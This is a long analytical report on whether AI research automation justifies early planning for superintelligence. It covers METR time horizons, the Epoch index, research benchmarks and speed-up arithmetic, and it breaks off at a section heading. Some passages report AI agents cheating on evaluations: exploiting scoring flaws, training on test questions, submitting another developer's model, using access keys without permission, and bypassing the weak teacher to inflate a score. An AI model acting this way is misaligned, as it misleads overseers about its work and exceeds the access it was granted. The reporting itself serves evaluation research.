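# Judging when progress in AI research tools justifies early planning for superintelligence

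## What is being forecast, and what early planning means

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. It became ordinary practice at the leading companies within about two years. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

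Some researchers and company heads take this trend as a reason to prepare for superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Early planning is preparation that begins before superintelligence is certain or imminent, and it ranges from modest steps such as measurement to burdensome limits on development. Whether better research tools justify any of it depends on a chain of inferences. People who disagree about the answer often use the same words for different forecasts.

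### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages. Researchers think of ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, and then they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas.

Coding has been automated fastest. Analysis is partly automated too, since AI systems already draw the charts and look for patterns across many runs. Running a small experiment can be as simple as executing a file, but a large training run uses many machines at once, and engineers watch it for signs of failure and intervene partly by rule of thumb. There is little data on how well AI systems do that job. In one early experiment on research ideas, AI systems could predict which of two proposals would score better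 on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance), in some cases beating human experts. Picking the better of two proposals is a much narrower task than deciding what a laboratory should work on next.

Anthropic divides work by how much the worker has to decide, a distinction that cuts across these stages. A new employee gets a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic says Claude can now handle the first two kinds of work and matches or outperforms skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably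 supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

So how easily a task can be handed over seems to depend less on its stage than on how clearly someone can state the goal and how quickly a machine can check the result. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research is unusually well suited in both respects, because the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI tools lag in "research taste", the judgement of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

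How much that residue matters is already disputed. A sceptic can say that choosing the problem is what counts and everything else is assistance. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well. The reply is plausible, but Anthropic is describing its own product, largely from its own records.

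### From research tool to superintelligence

Four things need separating here, because evidence for one often passes as evidence for the next.

A useful research tool raises the output of people who still direct the work. Nothing about it implies that the people could leave.

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems could do the research without humans. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this capability automatability and define it as AI making technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that a company might still employ humans after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. The threshold is also less sharp than this definition suggests. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of dated quotations, includes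 three milestones from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a sector producing with no humans in it. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. A laboratory could therefore reach adequacy and still be far better off keeping its staff.

A superhuman AI researcher does every part of AI research better than the best human researchers. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, adds that such a system is faster than a human and cheap enough to run in many copies. A later model from the same group specifies 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents. *AI 2027* also defines a more capable system, the "superintelligent AI researcher", which is vastly better than the best humans, though the definition still covers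 only AI research.

Superintelligence covers nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ on how far it must surpass humans. *AI 2027* defines it as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers defined it as exceeding the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher will lead to either kind of superintelligence requires a claim that AI's capabilities will broaden. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI systems, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. In their models, narrow capabilities can advance rapidly without broad ones doing so.

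In 2026, the United States government has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. An official who uses the term this way is not necessarily forecasting AI that exceeds human ability.

### Three senses of "recursive self-improvement"

The term "recursive self-improvement" blurs these distinctions. In a research note published by METR, which measures AI capabilities and assesses their risks, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill identify three senses in use. Some writers use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others require the feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark use it to mean fully autonomous improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

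Nearly every technology qualifies in the loosest sense. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Either of the two stricter senses can hold without the other. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still see progress slow, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them. Progress could also accelerate while humans still set the direction.

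People use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, which causes confusion. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. A month later Anthropic, in its own report, reserved the phrase for the fully autonomous case and said, "We are not there yet." The two statements are compatible, but someone who read both could easily think the company had retreated from an earlier claim. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which laboratories' productivity gains compound. Technical writing has the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and complained that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are applied to very different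 ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts AI research.

Cunningham and Whitfill decided to stop using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They write instead of "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. That term is better for most purposes, and wherever "recursive self-improvement" appears below, I state which sense I mean.

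In this report, "intelligence explosion" means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which is how Chan, Winter and colleagues use the term. Cunningham and colleagues define it mathematically, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is impossible in a physical system. In this report's sense, an explosion driven by software alone requires much more than self-sustaining acceleration, because progress might feed on itself and still speed up only modestly or briefly.

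### Where the question comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first machine smarter than any human would be the last invention people need ever make.

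That word is too strong. The argument needs a premise about returns, which Chalmers later stated openly as a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research has to wait for computing power or data, a better designer may produce only slightly better designs. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good directly. Good also started from a machine already beyond every human, whereas planners today start from tools that write code and have to ask whether progress will reach his starting point at all.

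The best-known discussion of when to act is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", published in October 2017 and announced in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the AI safety institute where he works. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with broadly human-level ability.) The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned calm. Yudkowsky argues that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it makes reacting socially safe, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door. Grace (2021), in a reply, restated the essay's claim as a prediction that no future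 development will prove the problem clearly enough to give the world the kind of common knowledge a fire alarm creates.

Yudkowsky supported this with historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky granted that people also say "decades away" when it is true, but argued that the two situations feel the same from inside. Because he chose these cases, they cannot show how often experts are wrong in this way. His claim about disagreement has held up better. He imagined future sceptics remarking that no AI was writing computer science papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that an automated pipeline has since written one that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning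 conference, but they note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. That caveat makes the paper the kind of arguable sign he had in mind.

He concluded that anyone who proposes waiting should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when to start. He complained that no one had described an alarm and argued convincingly for how much time it would leave and which projects should begin only after it.

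Meanwhile, AI companies made automating AI research a goal. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away", according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Clark told Axios in May 2026 that he saw a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. These forecasters have a stake in the outcome, but their forecasts also describe what the companies are trying to build.

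### Grades of early planning

"Preparing for superintelligence" can mean anything from a staff survey to an international halt to AI development, and an argument for one does little to justify the other. It helps to grade preparations by how much people must spend or give up for them and how easily someone can undo them.

Measuring and reporting are the least burdensome forms of early planning. Companies can record how researchers divide their time, how they split spending between people and computing power, and how often an AI system subverts the controls on it. Some of this takes little effort, but checking afterward how many AI-made errors reviewers missed takes much more. Reporting could also reveal commercial secrets, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. If a reporting rule turns out to be pointless,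 a government can repeal it with little lost.

Institutions and technical safeguards cost more and take longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought in March 2025, considers a century of technological progress within a few years, bringing new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose emergency response plans, isolated networks for testing automated researchers, legal limits on how governments use AI, and medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats. They argue that work on many of these has to start now because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Several, most obviously medical countermeasures, would be worth having even if superintelligence never came.

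Limits on development are the early measures with the most serious drawbacks. They include conditions that a company must meet before it continues to train or deploy systems, caps on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and outright pauses. These limits would delay whatever good the technology would do, and they could be abused. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except one it favours. A company that pauses alone can resume training later, but it may permanently lose its lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to happen, several laboratories in more than one country would have to agree on what triggers a pause and what lifts it. They would also need a way to detect training runs, which are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

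Building the means to verify a pause therefore belongs with the institutions and safeguards, and only the pause itself would limit development. Someone can consistently want those means built now and oppose a pause.

### Five links and a decision

The inference from research tools to planning runs through five claims.

1. Capability: AI systems can do a large and growing share of real research tasks. Doubt enters because benchmarks favour tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring.
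2. Productivity: doing those tasks makes AI research as a whole go faster. Anthropic has already found human code review becoming a bottleneck as its systems produce more code.
3. Dates: the trends will continue long enough to indicate roughly when research becomes fully automated. An exponential curve may turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, and chips or electricity may run short.
4. Acceleration: automated research would feed on itself strongly enough to outrun diminishing returns.
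5. Superintelligence: gains in AI research would carry over to nearly all other cognitive work.

Doubts about the individual claims compound. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole sequence about a 33% chance. But steady progress without acceleration might also lead to superintelligence, only later and with more warning, so if the fourth claim is false, that affects when superintelligence arrives more than whether it does.

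The decision that follows the five claims involves a different kind of doubt. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how bad it would be to prepare too late, how much harm a false alarm would do, and how long each preparation takes. A one-in-three chance could easily justify a reporting rule, while people might still dispute whether it justifies a long pause.

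## Measuring the research tasks AI systems can do

Evidence for the first claim, that AI systems can do a large and growing share of real research tasks, comes mostly from tests. The most widely quoted result is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A government minister can picture two hours of an engineer's work more easily than they can interpret a score of 70% on a coding test.

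The hours describe how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI system runs. AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by assembling a suite of tasks. The suite it described in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) consists of software and research tasks that take a person between one second and 16 hours. Each task must be a coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Each task also needs a success criterion that a program can check.

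*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times people on its tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR records two hours. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

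The agent now attempts every task in six independent runs, and human reviewers go through suspicious runs looking for cheating. For the last step, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability of success, p, for a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

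h₈₀ = h / 2^(1.39/β)

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The 50% horizon is about two and a half doublings longer than the 80% horizon, which makes β about 0.57. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

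The 80% horizon is so much shorter because success declines gradually with task length rather than dropping off suddenly at two hours. A model sometimes fails even on short tasks, and its failure rate falls to one in five only on tasks much shorter than two hours. Extending the same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at around half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

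An average success rate of 50% also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again helps only with the mixed ones. A laboratory that wanted to delegate two-hour jobs would first have to learn which ones the model consistently fails.

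### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite called Time Horizon 1.1. The first four values below come from those estimates, and the last two come from later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
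| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the old task suite to 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one, although the model hadn't changed. METR says the new estimates generally fall within the confidence intervals of the old ones, which is reassuring about the method but also shows how wide those intervals are.

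METR made a second revision in March 2026, correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty added to a fit to stop it from following noise. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Their values probably changed most because these models pass most of the suite, so their fitted curves cross the 50% line beyond most of the tasks. The penalty flattens the curve, which pushes a crossing there further out. The first four values in the table predate the correction.

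Neither revision comes close to explaining the overall rise of more than 250-fold in three years. The individual figures are rough, but the upward trend is among the best-established findings in the field.

The latest figure sounds much less impressive at a higher success rate. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. Which horizon matters depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes. A 50% chance of finishing two days' work is very valuable if a program can check the answer in seconds, but it may be worth nothing if a person has to spend a day checking it.

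### Where the measure breaks down

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, had already described the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and more of the long ones rely on guesses about how long a human would take. Once a model passes nearly everything, its failures on a handful of tasks determine the task length at which it is estimated to succeed 50% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for that length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

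Cheating makes time-horizon estimates much more uncertain. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ only in how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The more leniently these runs are treated, the longer the estimated horizon. Scoring such a run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but scoring it as a failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is more than 23 times the lowest, a bigger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6.

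METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. In the new fit, difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere the relation is close to METR's straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early gains from GPT-4 onward were thus easier than METR's scale implies, while the later gains look about as difficult as it implies.

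METR measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals who are new to it, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project would be quicker, by as much as ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam argues that the charts are badly misleading for this reason, and points to internal data from OpenAI and Google that put the 80% horizon on real research work at minutes. Part of the gap between those figures and METR's arises because companies judge a task's length by how long it takes their own staff, who already know the work. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain all of it, and he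 may be right.

METR has since widened the suite. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

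Adding longer tasks lets the suite measure more capable models, but timing humans on those tasks is expensive. To time one 160-hour task, METR would have to pay a professional for a month, and then find several more who also finish. Models have been outgrowing the suite faster than anyone can collect these times, so a larger share of the human times will probably be guesses as longer tasks are added.

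### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes a different approach to the ceiling problem. Any single benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a while, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder ones can still distinguish between models when easier ones no longer do.

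The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the published scores together. Nobody has to run every model on every benchmark, because two benchmarks can be compared through the models tested on both.

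A hypothetical example shows why this helps. On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and steepness 0.2, a model with capability 150 would score about 88% and a model with capability 160 about 98%, which makes the ten-point difference in capability look small. On a harder benchmark with difficulty 160 and the same steepness, the two models would score about 12% and 50%.

Epoch's scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch fixed it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5. The best score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In an earlier analysis of data to the end of 2025, Epoch found that the best score had been rising about 90% faster since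 April 2024 than before.

The public frontier has moved steadily for two years, at the faster pace it picked up in 2024. But on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a METR estimate reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A company that started behind can speed up without the frontier speeding up, and Naam thinks catching up accounts for much of Anthropic's gain in the public record.

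The index can also be used to estimate time horizons beyond METR's 16-hour limit. Naam notes that among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a gain of about five index points. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is reasonable as a guess but unreliable as a measurement, because it extends the relation into a range where nobody has reliably observed it. And if none of the underlying benchmarks tests whether a model can pick a worthwhile research problem, combining them into an index won't measure that ability.

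### Tests of AI research itself

A few studies have given agents AI research tasks and compared their results with those of human researchers. The studies differ mainly in how much a person decides before the agent starts.

*RE-Bench* (2024), the earliest of these benchmarks, specified nearly everything about each task in advance. Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR built seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a low-level program for a graphics chip run faster. Each came with working starter code and an automatic score, on which 0 meant no improvement on that code and 1 meant matching a strong reference solution. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starter code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

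The agents could split their time on each problem across several attempts and keep the best result. With two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, again split across several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times faster than the experts did, and one wrote a faster chip program than any expert, but agents gained much less from extra time.

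These results are out of date because the agents ran on models from 2024. METR later absorbed RE-Bench into its time-horizon suite, and current models have reached the top of the range that suite can measure. The design is still useful because it compares agents with experts at several time limits. A comparison at a single limit would have made the agents look either far better or far worse than the experts, depending on the limit.

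*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, tests how well AI agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent receives a small raw model, a benchmark on which to improve it, one high-end chip and ten hours. It chooses its own method and can search the web, gather training data and run experiments. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, brought its models to an average score of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers.

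That comparison is unfair to both sides, because the developers had far more than ten hours and one chip but had to produce a good all-round assistant, while the agent could train for one test. Agents did better than developers in a narrow enough case. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, against 67% for Google's own version. Stronger models have appeared since, so 23.2% is better read as a starting point than a limit.

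Some agents cheated here too. They trained on the test questions, downloaded and submitted a model that someone else had already post-trained, or used access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. Such cheating spoils a benchmark score, and in a laboratory it could spoil a research result that other work builds on.

Anthropic's April 2026 project on weaker models supervising stronger ones came closer to ordinary research because nobody knew a good answer in advance. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researcher looks for a training method that brings out the stronger model's full ability despite errors in the labels. The score is the share the method recovers of the gap between the weak model's performance and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and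 the stronger model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the stronger model to 75% using the weak model's labels scores 0.75.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on an open problem in AI safety, using methods from earlier work, and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for another five days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of roughly $18,000. From these results, the agents appear to have outperformed the specialists.

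The agents' best method did less well in follow-up tests. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on new maths tasks but only 0.47 on coding tasks. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Agents also looked for ways around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually correct, and had the strong model choose that answer, bypassing the weak teacher entirely. People caught this because they knew what the score was supposed to measure. The project is good evidence that agents can search quickly for ways to raise a score, but weaker evidence that they find methods that work elsewhere.

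*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents without giving them a numerical score to improve. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so they could not simply look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering. The papers' original authors then judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude, had much the same result.

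Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may judge a different answer harshly. This is still the most informative of the four studies for planning, because the task in the other three was to raise a score, and this is the only one in which the engineering could succeed while the research failed.

### Choosing problems and judging results

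This evidence covers the stages of AI research very unevenly. It is most plentiful for the coding involved in designing experiments. Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and neglect generating and prioritising ideas. They also report that, even in debugging, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

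Public tests of how well agents run experiments cover only small jobs, such as those that take one chip and ten hours, and not training runs that occupy thousands of machines for months. The best figures on those larger runs come from inside OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them.

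The four studies test analysis only in part. Agents in all of them had to read their own results to decide what to try next. But the tests rarely measure whether an agent can tell a real finding from an artefact, because the agent can rely on the automatic score for that. The agent that dropped the weak teacher had correctly identified a real pattern in its data, but the pattern was useless for the question Anthropic cared about.

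Almost none of this work tests whether AI systems can choose a research problem. People chose the problems in all four studies and in METR's suite. The November update is the first of these efforts to test something close to it. METR had models design new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a result could mislead. METR's researchers do much the same in their daily work. Its staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. The staff are demanding judges and share one organisation's idea of what is useful, but that is unlikely to explain why no design met their standard. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

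Some evidence points the other way, including the early experiment in which AI systems compared research proposals. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which next steps are worth taking. If that skill carries over to their own proposals, a laboratory could have AI agents write thousands of mostly mediocre ones and pick out the few good ones, and the gap would close faster than the November results suggest.

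One cause of the unevenness is that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains in coding and maths, works best when a program can check an answer quickly. Benchmarks need quick checking too, so the research tasks that are easiest to test are also the ones that developers can most easily train models to do. Progress on these tasks will tend to be faster than progress on the rest, which ought to worry anyone who relies on the tests. How far ability on checkable tasks carries over to the others is an open question, and it cannot be settled by a longer time horizon.

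Tests of judgement are also slow. METR's staff had to read and score every proposed evaluation, and it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was good. If planners wait until judgement is measured as regularly as coding, two or three new generations of models could easily come out before the first convincing results.

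## From AI use in laboratories to faster research

An AI system that codes very well might still do little to speed up the laboratory that uses it, because writing code is only part of developing a model. The second claim in the chain is about research uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply the speed of AI research. People conflate two kinds of uplift, in how much one worker gets done and in how fast the models improve. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic staff estimated the uplift in one worker's output at about 12. Outside evaluators found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier.

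### The arithmetic of a partly automated job

Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and 60% on everything else, such as choosing problems, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. AI makes the coding ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. A project that took 100 days now takes 60 + 4 = 64, so the research goes 100/64 = 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still need 60 days, so research could never go more than 1.67 times as fast.

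In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. After the tenfold gain, coding takes only 4 of the 64 days, so doubling its speed again would save two days. If AI instead halved the time spent on the other work, the project would take 34 days, and research would go almost three times as fast as it did at the start.

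The tools can also create work. If people had to spend ten extra days checking the AI's code, the project would take 74 days instead of 64, and the speed-up would fall from 1.56 to 1.35. Anthropic's code review bottleneck is an example. Anthropic also reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, but in practice researchers can often substitute one for the other. When code takes little effort to write, they can build five versions of an idea and test them all instead of debating which is best. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a power. If code has a weight of 0.4, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3, and adding more code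 can keep raising output without limit. Under fixed proportions, making coding eight times faster multiplies output by only 1.54. Which estimate is closer depends on how far extra experiments can replace careful thought, and on whether the laboratory has the computing power to run them.

Both formulas require knowing how researchers divided their time before the tools arrived. The 40% above is only an illustration, and Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly published other kinds of information. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations build time-tracking software for this purpose, which would be more informative than another benchmark.

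### Anthropic's figures for code and experiments

Anthropic's records attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code. This figure is conservative because the remaining lines include files that other programs generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Neither percentage measures time saved. An engineer could let Claude write every line and still spend the whole day deciding what the code should do and checking whether it does.

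Output per person comes closer to measuring speed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code implies for research, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree. His post and the discussion under it show that if people spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of that work went with a fixed amount of code, a coding tool could at most double their code output. By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise would require engineers to have spent at least 87.5% of their time coding in 2024, which seems too high for people who also design and review systems. So either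 code is replacing other kinds of work, or much of it is code that people would previously have done without.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for four years, so it did not gain four years of research. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's post describes something similar in product development, where the tools make it easier to try more ideas in code but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

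Anthropic's most striking result comes from a test it repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

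The 52-fold speed-up measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training, because the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and code that specialists have already tuned for months has much less. The comparison between models, and with the skilled person, is still fair because all of them worked on the same task. It supports Anthropic's claim that Claude is now superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment.

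If Claude helped only with work of that kind, the speedup would soon reach the ceiling in the arithmetic. Evidence about research judgement therefore matters more than another gain in coding, and Anthropic has a little. The company took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

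These moments were picked because the human had chosen badly. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Asking Claude could save time for a researcher who already suspects a wrong turn, but a researcher who always took its advice would often swap a good step for a worse one.

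### The automation index

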